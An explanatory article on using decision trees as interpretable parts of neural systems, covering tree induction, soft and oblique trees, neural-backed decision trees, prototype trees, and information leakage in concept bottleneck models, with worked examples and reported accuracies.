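# Decision trees as interpretable components inside opaque AI systems

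## What is a decision tree, and where can one sit inside an opaque system?

A decision tree is a model that reaches its output through a sequence of tests. A case starts at the root, where the first test sends it down one of two or more branches. Each branch leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds the answer. The answer may be a class ("repays the loan", "defaults") or a number. Researchers have used decision trees since the 1960s, and much of their appeal is that a person can trace how any one case got its answer. A person can't trace a neural network's output this way, because it comes from arithmetic on thousands to billions of learned weights, few of which mean anything on their own.

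Engineers therefore sometimes build a tree into a larger system whose other parts are neural networks, hoping that people can follow at least one step of what the system does. But the tree shows only how its inputs lead to its output, and in many of these systems a neural network computes those inputs.

### Growing a tree

*Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes a classic algorithm for growing a tree from data. The algorithm starts with a training set, a collection of cases whose correct class is already known. If all the cases belong to one class, it makes a leaf with that class. Otherwise it scores every available test by how well the test separates the classes, divides the cases by their outcomes on the best test, and repeats the procedure on each group. The test at an internal node is called a split.

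Quinlan's algorithm, ID3, scores splits by information gain. The starting point is entropy, which measures in bits how mixed a group is. For two classes with shares p and q,

H = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q.

A group of ten past borrowers, five who repaid and five who defaulted, has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two classes, because each class has a share of 0.5. Suppose a test on income sends four repayers and one defaulter one way, and one repayer and four defaulters the other. Each new group has shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so its entropy is 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722 bits. The groups are the same size, so their weighted average is also 0.722, and the information gain is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. A test that put three repayers and two defaulters in one group, and two repayers and three defaulters in the other, would gain only 0.029 bits, so the algorithm would choose the income test over it. A test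 that separated the classes perfectly would gain 1 bit.

Quinlan's illustration has fourteen Saturday mornings, nine suitable for an unspecified activity and five not. Testing outlook gains 0.246 bits of information, humidity 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so the tree tests outlook first, at the root. Every overcast morning in the data is suitable, so that branch ends in a leaf. Humidity then separates the sunny mornings without error, and wind does the same for the rainy ones. The finished tree has five leaves and does not test temperature.

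A case's path is the sequence of splits it follows from root to leaf. Each path can be read as an if-then rule, such as "if the outlook is sunny and the humidity is high, the morning is unsuitable." *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) gives this as the reason that a tree's structure and its individual predictions can both be inspected directly. The depth of a tree is the number of splits on its longest path, which is two in this example. With two-way splits, a tree of depth d has up to 2^d leaves, or 64 at depth 6 and more than a million at depth 20, but each case goes through at most d tests.

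The procedure is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best split at each step and never revisits it. Finding the smallest tree that fits the data is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general, and practical algorithms settle for a reasonably small tree. Without a limit, they keep splitting until the lower leaves fit accidents of a few cases, so practitioners cap the depth or prune the tree afterwards. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, reports that removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training cases could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error on new cases. So although a tree shows exactly how it sorts cases, its choice of splits is weak evidence about which inputs matter in the world.

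### Hard, soft and oblique trees

In a hard tree, each case follows exactly one branch at every split. Moving a split's threshold slightly leaves nearly every case on the same branch, but a case that does switch branches switches abruptly. This is a problem for gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, because it uses the slope of the error to decide which way to adjust each parameter, and the error has no useful slope as the threshold moves.

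Engineers who want to train a tree as they would a network use a soft tree, in which every branch gets a probability. In the version of Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, the probability of going right at node i is

p_i(x) = σ(w_i · x + b_i),

where x is the list of inputs, w_i and b_i are learned numbers, and σ is a function that squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. If the root gives 0.9 to the right branch and the next node gives 0.6 to its own right branch, the rightmost leaf receives 0.54, its neighbour 0.36, and everything on the left shares the remaining 0.10. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities.

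A soft tree can give an answer in at least three ways. One is to average all the leaves, weighted by their path probabilities, but every answer then depends on every split, and Frosst and Hinton point out that the explanation grows exponentially as a result. They use the single most probable leaf instead. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), in a survey of combinations of trees and neural networks, list a third way, taking the likelier branch at each split and so treating the soft tree as a hard one. These methods can disagree. Suppose the root gives 0.55 to the right, where the next split divides evenly, and 0.45 to the left, where the next split divides 0.9 to 0.1. Taking the likelier branch at each split leads right, to a leaf with probability 0.275, while the most probable leaf is on the left, with probability 0.405. The hard tree read off after training is therefore not quite the model that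 the training optimised. Frosst and Hinton reduce the difference by multiplying the sum inside σ by a constant, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

An oblique tree differs in what a split tests. An ordinary split compares one input with a threshold, x_i > k. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of many inputs:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_d x_d + a_(d+1) > 0.

If the true boundary between two classes runs diagonally, a tree with single-input splits has to approximate it with a staircase, while a single oblique split, which combines several inputs, could match it. One drawback of oblique splits is that good ones take more computation to find. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* (Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, 1994) gives an upper bound of n·d distinct single-input splits for n cases with d inputs, few enough to try them all. For oblique splits, the bound is 2^d times the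 number of ways to choose d cases from n. With 100 cases and 10 inputs, there are up to 1,000 single-input splits and nearly 18 quadrillion oblique ones, so the paper's algorithm has to search for oblique splits by trial and adjustment.

Oblique trees are also harder to read. Murthy and colleagues concede in a footnote that an oblique tree with fewer leaves may still contain more information overall, because each test is more complex. Frosst and Hinton's trees are both soft and oblique. When they classify images of handwritten digits, every split assigns a weight to every pixel, and the reader has to interpret a picture of those weights at each node without a verbal description.

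### Why a forest loses what a tree has

Single trees often predict less accurately than people would like, and the common remedy is to grow many. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the data, considers only a random subset of the inputs at each split, and combines the trees' predictions by vote. Boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and forests F.

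Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, fitted one small tree to household incomes from the 2022 General Social Survey, and four sentences describe it completely, one for each leaf. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees of depth 6, with 64 leaves each, needs 500 × 64 = 32,000 such sentences. Every case lands in one leaf of each tree, and the prediction is a sum over those 500 leaves, so no single path explains it. Liu and colleagues propose extracting a short list of rules, which in effect replaces the ensemble with a different, smaller model.

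Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, reach a similar conclusion using complexity theory. Among other things, they ask whether a given set of input values is enough to fix the model's answer, whatever the remaining inputs are. A computer can settle this quickly for one tree, but for an ensemble the problem is coNP-complete, so a fast general method almost certainly does not exist. Limiting the size of the individual trees does not help, though limiting their number does. Even for a single tree, finding the smallest sufficient set of input values is NP-complete, because a path may contain unnecessary tests. These results describe how hard the problems are for a computer, which is different from how hard a model is for a person to understand.

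### Opacity, fidelity and faithfulness

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) treats opacity as the opposite of transparency, so a model is opaque to the extent that people do not understand its mechanism. He distinguishes several meanings of "transparent", two of which are directly relevant to trees.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Trees complicate this because their total size can grow much faster than the length of a path. A patient reader can follow one case through a tree of depth 20 but cannot survey the million leaves it might have. Lipton concludes that trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. How large a tree people can follow in practice is an empirical question.

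Decomposability requires each part of a model, including each input, to have its own intuitive explanation. Lipton's example of a node that meets this requirement is "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A small tree inside a larger system might have splits such as "unit 212 is above 0.37". This tree is simulatable because anyone can make the comparisons, but it isn't decomposable because nobody knows what unit 212 stands for.

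Two more terms describe how an explanation relates to the model it explains. Fidelity is agreement in outputs. If a tree and a network give the same answer on 940 of 1,000 cases, the tree's fidelity is 94 per cent. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the output. Suppose a network rejects loan applicants based on their postcode, and a tree trained to imitate it splits on income. If the rejected postcodes are where the poorer applicants live, the tree and the network will nearly always agree. The tree then has high fidelity but is unfaithful, because it gives a false account of why the network rejected those applicants.

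Low fidelity counts against an explanation, but high fidelity proves faithfulness only if two models that make the same predictions must also reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the field's practice relies on this assumption. They also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They worry that a judge might believe a plausible but unfaithful explanation attached to a prediction of reoffending. Since they expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. They also warn people who build readable models that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify.

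### Component trees and surrogate trees

A component tree performs part of the system's computation, while a surrogate tree is separate from the model it imitates. The practical way to tell them apart is to alter the tree and see whether the system's output changes.

TREPAN, an early algorithm covered in the survey by Li and colleagues, produces surrogate trees. It treats a trained network as a black box, feeds in cases, and records the network's outputs in place of the true labels. When there are too few real cases, it generates artificial ones. At each node, it picks the split that is expected to raise fidelity to the network most. Deleting the finished tree would not affect the network's outputs.

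The neural-backed decision tree, which the same survey covers, is a component. A trained image network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and a tree uses those numbers to assign the photograph a class. The tree's nodes are labeled with concepts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Changing a split in the tree changes how some photographs are classified.

A tree trained to imitate another model is not necessarily a surrogate for it. Frosst and Hinton use distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, to train a tree on a blend of the true labels and a network's predictions. At test time they discard the network and run the tree alone, so the tree is not acting as a surrogate.

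The basic arrangement for a component tree is

output = T(f(x)),

where x is the raw input, f is the front end, usually a neural network, and T is the tree. The front end might turn a photograph x into 512 numbers, and the tree then tests some of those numbers. Engineers can freeze f and grow a hard tree on its outputs by information gain, or make T soft and train both together by gradient descent. An ordinary tree on a table of named measurements is the special case f(x) = x. For a component tree the path is the actual computation from f(x) to the output, which a surrogate cannot offer, though whether T(f(x)) is explained when only T is readable is a separate question.

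### Five places for a tree

The most direct place to put a tree is in the last layer of a network. This layer normally turns the network's internal features into scores for the possible answers, but a tree can do this instead, as in the neural-backed tree.

A tree can also take human-named concepts as input. In a concept bottleneck model, the front end predicts concepts such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and the tree uses them to predict the species.

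Third, a tree can serve as a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. Each leaf then holds an action. If the state is already a few measured quantities, such as the angle and speed of a pole that the agent must balance, the tree needs no front end.

A tree can replace some neurons or a whole layer inside a network. The output is then h(T(f(x))), where f is the layers before the tree T and h is the layers after it.

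Finally, a tree can work alongside a language model, a network that reads and writes text. The language model may answer the questions at the tree's splits (such as "does this letter mention chest pain?"), or the tree may determine which step the language model carries out next.

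## What does a tree show when it replaces a network's final layer?

The final layer of an image classifier usually holds a table of weights with one row for each class. If x is the list of features from the earlier layers and w_k is the row for class k, then

score of class k = w_k · x,

where the dot stands for the inner product: multiply each feature by the matching weight and add up the results. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, chooses among all 1,000 at once. Its output therefore has no intermediate step, such as "animal", that a person could check on the way to "dog".

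*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) introduced the neural-backed decision tree, which replaces a network's final layer with a decision tree and keeps the earlier layers to supply the tree's input.

### Building the tree from the weights

The method starts with a trained network. A class scores highest when the features point in the same direction as its row of weights in the final layer, so the network tends to confuse classes with similar rows. Wan and colleagues scale the rows to equal length and cluster them. The clustering algorithm joins the two most similar classes into a group, then joins the next most similar pair of classes or groups, and continues until one group holds every class. These mergers form a tree in which each class is a leaf, each merger is an internal node, and the last merger is the root. Ten classes therefore give nine internal nodes, and 1,000 classes give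 999.

Each internal node below the root then gets a vector, which is the average of the rows for all the classes beneath it. At each split, the tree takes the inner product of each child's vector with the features and converts the two results into probabilities that add up to 1. As in Frosst and Hinton's soft tree, the answer comes from the leaf with the highest path probability.

A node's score is the average score of the classes beneath it, because the inner product with an average equals the average of the inner products. Wan and colleagues' program therefore computes the whole tree from the ordinary class scores.

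Suppose a network has four classes, and the clustering has paired cat with dog and plane with ship. For a photograph of a plane, the network gives scores of 2.0 to cat, 1.8 to dog, 3.3 to plane and 0.3 to ship. The cat-and-dog node scores 1.9 and the plane-and-ship node 1.8, giving probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475, so the first split slightly favors the wrong branch.

| Class | First split | Second split | Path probability |
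|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.29 |
| Dog | 0.525 | 0.450 | 0.24 |
| Plane | 0.475 | 0.953 | 0.45 |
| Ship | 0.475 | 0.047 | 0.02 |

A hard tree would take the more probable branch at the root and end at "cat". The soft tree predicts "plane" because the second split on that path is nearly certain, which outweighs the lower probability of the first. This makes the soft tree more accurate but a little harder to read, because the path to "plane" starts with the less probable branch and a reader must compare it with the other three paths to see why the tree predicts it.

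Averaging can also cause errors. If the score for ship were −3.0, plane would still have the highest score of the four, but the plane-and-ship node would average only 0.15. The first split would then give 0.85 to the animals, and the tree would predict "cat". Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it separates individual classes without regard to groups.

Wan and colleagues therefore train the network further with what they call a tree supervision loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and theirs has two parts:

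loss = β × (loss of the ordinary final layer) + ω × (loss of the tree).

Each part is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For the plane in the table, the tree's part is −ln 0.475 − ln 0.953, or about 0.74 + 0.05. Nearly all the penalty comes from the uncertain first split, so gradient descent mostly changes the weights and the front end to raise the probability of the correct branch there. The factor ω starts at zero, because the tree is meaningless until the class rows have formed, and it grows during training while β shrinks.

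### Accuracy against the plain network and earlier hybrids

Besides ImageNet, Wan and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The ImageNet row below is for a network called EfficientNet, and the other rows are for WideResNet. Figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Data | Unmodified network | Tree, most probable leaf | Tree, likelier branch at each split | Ordinary final layer after tree training |
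|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.62 | 97.55 | 97.55 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.09 | 82.97 | 82.21 | 82.87 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.65 | 67.72 | 64.39 | 68.51 |
| ImageNet | 77.23 | 76.60 | – | – |

The tree stays within a point of the unmodified network in every case and beats it on CIFAR-100. This comparison mixes two changes, the extra training and the new final step. To separate them, Wan and colleagues also ran the retrained network with its ordinary final layer, as shown in the last column. That version does about as well as the tree on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 points better on TinyImageNet. With ResNet18, a smaller network, the difference on TinyImageNet is 2.3 points. The gains seem to come from the training, while the tree itself lowers accuracy by between zero and about two points.

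Without the tree supervision loss, accuracy is much lower. A tree over ResNet18 gets 61.93 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.09 per cent with the loss and 75.92 per cent for the plain network.

Accuracy also depends on how the hierarchy is built. On TinyImageNet, again with ResNet18, the clustered tree reaches 64.23 per cent. A tree that follows WordNet's categories reaches 60.26, and one grown on the network's features by information gain reaches 52.09. An oblique tree grown on the same features with Murthy and colleagues' algorithm reaches only 15.63. Wan and colleagues attribute the poor results of the last two trees to overfitting. They think WordNet does worse than clustering because it groups classes by meaning, while the network needs them grouped by appearance. For example, WordNet puts birds nearer to cats than to planes, but in photographs a bird against the sky looks more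 like a plane.

Earlier hybrids of trees and networks usually lost more accuracy than neural-backed trees. One of them, CNN-RNN, used the same WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and reached 76.23 per cent, almost seven points below the neural-backed tree. On ImageNet, a hybrid called XOC reached 60.77 per cent, while its underlying network reached 78.31 alone. Wan and colleagues also claim a 15-point lead on ImageNet over the strongest earlier hybrid, Network of Experts, which reached 61.29. Much of that gap comes from the underlying networks, since Network of Experts used the much older AlexNet and improved on its accuracy by 4.7 points. A neural-backed tree using ResNet18 reached 61.26. All these results date from 2020 or earlier and come from the image networks of the time.

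*HCL-FF* (2026) borrows the clustering of class weights to sort classes into coarse and fine groups, but uses the groups to train a network rather than explain it. In *Neurosymbolic Decision Trees* (2025), a node's test can be a neural network, and a network trained for one tree can be reused in another. When the new tree had to learn a related rule, reusing one trained test gave better results than starting with none. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses soft trees as surrogates, each approximating a model's behaviour around a single case.

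### Where the node names come from

The clustering produces unnamed groups of classes. Wan and colleagues then name each group after the most specific WordNet category that covers all its classes, so a node above "cat" and "dog" becomes "mammal". The name is a guess about an existing node, and the construction doesn't force the node to sort images by that category.

WordNet sometimes has no suitable name for a group, because its nouns cover kinds of object and not settings or shapes. For example, fish and boats are both found in water, and pencils and wires are both cylindrical. In *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), an article for a wider audience, Wan and colleagues report names for every node of a CIFAR-10 tree but only some nodes of a tree for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The quality of the groups also depends on the network. WideResNet's tree for CIFAR-10 separates all the animals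 from all the vehicles at the root, whereas the tree from a network that was four points less accurate grouped frog, cat and airplane together.

Wan and colleagues test a node's name with classes that were absent from training. If the root of a CIFAR-10 tree separates animals from vehicles, it should send elephants, which are not in CIFAR-10, to the animal side. They collect images of such classes, pass them through the node and count how many go to the expected side. If the share is low, they try another name. At the root of the WideResNet tree, between 80 and 95 per cent went to the expected side.

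Other names did less well. With ResNet18 as the front end and new classes from TinyImageNet, accuracy was 75 per cent for animal against vehicle, 68 for carnivore against ungulate (hoofed animal), and 55 for placental against vertebrate. Each node has only two answers, so guessing would be right about half the time, and 55 per cent is little evidence for a name. The last two categories also overlap, because placental mammals are vertebrates. The plain ResNet18 scored 8 to 16 points lower on these tests, but it was at a disadvantage on the narrower pairs because it could also name a class outside both groups.

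A node can also pass this test and still respond to something besides what its name describes, because testing it on animals and vehicles doesn't show how it treats pictures of neither. When Wan and colleagues fed a CIFAR-10 tree photographs of seashores, it sent 88 per cent of them to a group of vehicles with blue surroundings and labelled most of those "ship", although they contained no ships. The network had evidently learned to rely on the water.

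### The features behind each split

Even an accurate name doesn't tell a reader how the node reaches its result. If the vectors of its two children are v₁ and v₂, the node chooses the first child when

(v₁ − v₂) · x > 0.

This is an oblique split on all 512 of ResNet18's features. Nobody has named these features, so a reader can't check the sum or say what change in the photograph would reverse the split's result. The splits fail Lipton's requirement of decomposability, as does the invented test on "unit 212".

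With the shortcut for computing the tree, anyone who has the network's class scores and the hierarchy can calculate every probability in the tree. The tree therefore shows how those scores combine into an answer, but not how the front end produced them.

Wan and colleagues concede that insight is harder to get when a network also predicts the intermediate decisions. They therefore adopt a different standard, calling a model interpretable if a person can tell when it has made a sizable mistake. A reader who sees a truck in the photograph and the path "animal, mammal, cat" can tell that the error began at the first step without knowing what the network's features mean. Their surveys, which compare these paths with heat maps of important pixels, use the same standard.

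Wan and colleagues also used the paths to find ambiguous photographs. If a tree is nearly certain at every split except one, the image may fit both branches of that split equally well. They looked for ImageNet photographs for which the tree's certainty varied most from node to node. About half of those they display contain two objects that could each justify a label. A similar search using the plain network's scores turned up many images with no visible ambiguity.

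This works well for mistakes that put an image in the wrong group, but it doesn't help when the network picks the right groups for the wrong reason. If the network recognises a ship by the water around it, the path is still correct, "vehicle" and then "ship", so a reader would see nothing wrong.

Some researchers don't consider a soft tree with weighted sums readable. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) compares several models for decisions about bridges. It classes ordinary and oblique hard trees as directly interpretable, but rates its own soft tree, which has more than 400 parameters, as offering little or no interpretability, like the neural network. The soft tree was almost as accurate as the network.

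### Nodes that compare image patches

A designer can show what a node detects instead of naming it. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) place a picture at every split. Their ProtoTree identifies a scarlet tanager, for example, by finding patches that resemble a red chest and a black wing, but none that resembles a black stripe near the eye.

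The front end turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each corresponding roughly to one region. Every node holds a vector of the same length, its prototype. The node measures the distance d from its prototype to the closest vector in the grid, and the probability of going right, which means that the feature is present, is

p = e^(−d).

A perfect match gives a probability of 1, a distance of 0.1 gives 0.90 and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. Gradient descent trains the prototypes and the front end together. After training, Nauta and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest vector from a training photograph so they can display the matching patch. This barely changes accuracy, because each prototype is already almost identical to its replacement.

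ProtoTree was tested on 200 species of bird and 196 types of car. For the birds, a tree of height 9 starts with 511 prototypes. Removing branches whose leaves favour no class leaves about 202 of them, again with hardly any loss of accuracy. A single tree then classifies 82.2 per cent of birds and 86.6 per cent of cars correctly. ProtoPNet, an earlier network that adds up its similarities to about 2,000 prototypes without a tree, got 79.2 and 86.1 per cent, though with a different front end. Networks not designed to be interpretable got around 86 to 88 per cent on birds and almost 94 on cars, so a single ProtoTree is about four to seven points less accurate. Averaging five trees recovers most of that difference, but a reader may then have to follow as many as 45 comparisons for one photograph.

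One advantage of ProtoTree over the neural-backed tree is that its predictions rarely change when it is read as a hard tree, following only the likelier branch at each split. The hard tree gives the same answer as the soft tree for 98.7 per cent of the bird photographs, and its path has about eight splits on average.

The displayed patches are useful only if images the network treats as similar also look similar to the reader. Nauta and colleagues admit that it was not always clear why the model treated an image as similar to a prototype. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, investigated the problem in ProtoPNet, which also compares vectors inside a network. They took photographs in which the network had correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head, and added noise too faint for a person to see. The network then matched the prototype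 to the bird's stomach with a higher similarity score, and still classified the photographs correctly.

In a more realistic experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet after applying strong JPEG compression to the images of half the bird species. For test photographs from those species, the similarity scores fell sharply when they supplied the uncompressed versions, although a person can hardly tell the two apart. The network was relying partly on traces of compression, which a reader could not have learned from the displayed patches. They did not test ProtoTree, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but its splits depend on the same kind of distance.

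The patches can also mark the wrong part of the picture. Each vector in the grid may depend on much or even all of the photograph, but ProtoTree displays only a small rectangle at the corresponding position. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested these rectangles in ProtoPNet and ProtoTree by deleting the pixels that were supposed to matter most and measuring how far the similarity score fell (*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*). Two other methods located pixels that mattered more. In one example, ProtoTree appears to compare only tree branches, but it is also using the bird.

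This casts doubt on some of the biases that prototype trees seem to expose. Nauta and colleagues show a node that separates grey catbirds from black terns by a green leaf, and interpret this as a sign that the model has learned to use the background. They may be right, but Xu-Darme and colleagues find that the imprecise rectangles often suggest a reliance on background that largely disappears with more faithful methods. Determining whether the model really uses the background requires analysing the front end.

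*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a study with human participants, also found a gap between people's judgements of similarity and the similarities computed by both prototype models. In pilot tests, the full ProtoTree overwhelmed participants, so the researchers asked them to make only the last two decisions on a path. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's questionnaire for seeking fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people's answers vary widely. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than its existence.

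### Splits with only a few inputs

A weighted sum is easier to read if most of its weights are zero. In *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees*, Good, Kovach and colleagues (2023) learn such sums together with the tree that uses them. They first grow a tree on the current sums, choosing the most informative splits as usual. They then hold the tree fixed and adjust the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Finally, they discard the tree, grow a new one on the improved sums, and repeat the cycle. The tree is soft during training, and they can make it hard at the end.

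The resulting trees can be very small. On a standard set of 178 wines of three types, the hard version uses two splits on average and is right 98.3 per cent of the time, while an ordinary tree uses 8.5 splits and is right 90.4 per cent of the time. An example with somewhat stronger penalties can be described in one sentence: wines low in flavanoids, protein concentration and hue are type 3, the remaining wines low in proline and alcohol are type 2, and the rest are type 1. Wine is an easy case, since plain logistic regression, which uses a single weighted sum for each type, does equally well. On a harder set of car evaluations, the method gets 99.2 per cent with 29 splits, against 97.7 per cent with 95 splits for an ordinary tree and 92.6 per cent for logistic regression.

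Image tasks also show the trade-off between a tree's size and its accuracy. On handwritten digits, Good and colleagues add a penalty that gives neighbouring pixels similar weights, so that each split looks like a smooth pattern of pen strokes. A hard tree with nine splits is 92.2 per cent accurate, and one with 162 splits is 96.1 per cent accurate. On small pictures of clothing, accuracy is 80.2 per cent with eight splits and 85.9 per cent with 98. Good and colleagues leave harder images to future work.

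The wine tree is readable because its inputs are named measurements, such as alcohol and proline, that reach the tree without passing through a network. The same method could reduce each split on ResNet18's 512 features to a handful of them, but a reader would still not know what those features meant. For photographs, a front end must be trained to produce named inputs, as in trees whose nodes test human-named concepts.

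## What does a tree show when it reads named concepts, and what leaks past it?

In a concept bottleneck model, the final step T takes only human-named concepts as input. The front end f, here called the concept predictor, might turn a photograph x of a bird into a list ĉ of values for "white belly", "hooked beak" and a hundred other concepts, and the output is T(ĉ). When T is a tree, every split tests a named concept, unlike splits on ResNet18's 512 features, which have no names. Training needs extra labelling, because the data must record the true concepts c for each case as well as the correct answer y.

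Named inputs also let people correct the model while it is in use. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs by setting that concept to "yes". The final step then recomputes its answer from the corrected list of concepts. Researchers call this an intervention, and it helps only if the value labelled "bone spurs" represents bone spurs and nothing else.

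### Independent, sequential and joint training

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish three ways to train such a model. Independent training fits the two parts separately: f learns to predict the concepts from x, and T learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. Sequential training fits f in the same way, but T then learns from the predicted values. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce

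λ × (loss on the concepts) + (loss on the answer).

A large λ puts more weight on getting the concepts right. At λ = 0 the concepts drop out altogether, leaving an ordinary network.

The final step can receive soft concepts, which are probabilities, or hard concepts, which are those probabilities rounded to yes or no. A tree grown on hard concepts only tests whether each value is above one half, so it gives the same answers if it later receives the probabilities. A tree grown on soft concepts can set a threshold anywhere, such as 0.7 or 0.93, which lets extra information through.

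An ordinary hard tree can't take part in joint training, which relies on gradient descent. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) therefore train the concept predictor jointly with a simple linear layer, then grow trees on the predictor's concept values.

### How a probability can carry more than its name

Ragkousis and Parbhoo give the example of red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. The concepts available to their tree don't distinguish the two species, so a tree that reads only yes or no can't separate them, but one that reads probabilities can. The concept predictor gives a solid breast pattern a probability below 70 per cent for red-bellied woodpeckers and a higher one for the vast majority of red-headed ones. Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest this is because the red-headed bird's breast is plain white, while the red-bellied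 bird's often shows orange dots.

This is leakage: information about the answer reaches the final step through the concept values although it is not part of the concepts' meaning. Ragkousis and Parbhoo define its amount as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H(y | c) is the average entropy left in the answer once the hard concepts are known, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the average entropy left once the probabilities are known too.

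Suppose there are 50 red-headed and 50 red-bellied woodpeckers, all recorded as having a solid breast. The hard concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. If 40 red-headed and 10 red-bellied birds get a probability above 0.7 and the rest get less, each group has shares of 0.8 and 0.2. These are the same shares as after the income test on the ten borrowers, so the leakage is 0.278 bits. A split at 0.7 classifies 80 of the 100 birds correctly.

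In the same example, leakage would cause correct interventions to lower the tree's accuracy. If a person looked at the birds, confirmed that every breast is solid and set every value to 1, the tree would classify all of them as red-headed. Its accuracy would fall from 80 to 50 per cent.

In this example the probabilities reflect something a person could see. Joint training can also turn them into a code for the answer, because this lowers the loss on the answer. Parisini and colleagues trained models on an artificial task with two concepts, in which the answer is yes if at least one concept is present. With λ = 0.01, the values for the first concept were distributed more like the answer than like the concept. With λ = 1, they still carried extra information, but rounding them gave practically the same concept accuracy as a model without leakage. Concept accuracy is therefore a poor test for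 leakage.

Parisini and colleagues also describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the biopsy's concepts covers this, so the model might learn to encode it in the value for tumour grade. A clinician who corrected the grade would then change the recommended treatment for a reason unrelated to the grade.

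### Locating leakage leaf by leaf

Ragkousis and Parbhoo found that comparing a tree grown on hard concepts with one grown on probabilities doesn't work well for finding leakage. Even if both trees test the same concept at the root, different thresholds can send different cases down each branch, and the splits below may then have nothing in common.

Their method separates the two kinds of split. They first grow a tree on the true hard concepts, with a minimum number of cases per leaf. For the training cases in each leaf, they then replace the values of the concepts on its path with predicted probabilities and leave the other concepts hard. They try to grow a new tree from that leaf with the same minimum. The original tree had no further allowed split there, so any split in the new tree comes from the probabilities. A new case goes through the hard tree first and continues into the extension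 if its leaf has one.

For sequential models, Ragkousis and Parbhoo also calibrate the probabilities, adjusting them so that about 70 per cent of the cases given a probability of 0.7 have the concept. A reader can then take "less than 70 per cent likely" literally. They don't calibrate the values in jointly trained models, because those values no longer represent the predictor's confidence.

The information gain of the first new split estimates the leakage. The leaf's entropy before the split approximates H(y | c), because the tree has already split the cases on the hard concepts, and the weighted entropy after the split approximates H(y | ĉ, c). A gain calculated on the training cases can also include chance patterns, especially in small leaves.

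A small example uses only the handwritten digits 6, 8 and 9. The concepts are the digit's length, thickness and width, each with levels such as small, medium and large, and the hard tree has fifteen paths. On path 14 its accuracy is 44.91 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the three digits. Splitting the leaf on the probability that the digit's length is "large" raises accuracy there to 57.70 per cent, with a leakage of 0.230 bits.

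With a jointly trained concept predictor, accuracy on the same path rises to 80.65 per cent and leakage rises to 0.968 bits. Three classes have an entropy of at most 1.585 bits, so this split removes at least three fifths of the uncertainty that the hard concepts left. A value that carries this much extra information about the class is no longer much of a measurement of shape, even if it is labelled as one.

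Leakage also varies between paths. The sequential method extended three of the fifteen paths, and accuracy on two of these rose by only 0.9 and 4.3 points. The joint method extended six, and accuracy on one of them rose from 52.57 to 90.72 per cent. The combined tree shows which rules use only hard concepts and which depend on a probability, whereas any split may leak in a tree grown on probabilities from the root.

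The amount of leakage the method finds depends on the minimum leaf size. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also predicted whether intensive-care patients would survive, using scores for the failure of six organ systems as concepts. With at least 150 patients per leaf, the tree needed a predicted probability to divide patients with moderate kidney failure. Those whose predicted probability of moderate failure was above 80 per cent were more likely to survive. With a minimum of 70, the tree divided the same patients by the state of their heart and circulation, an ordinary hard concept, and the leak disappeared. Some of the measured leakage may therefore come from stopping the hard tree before it has used all its concepts.

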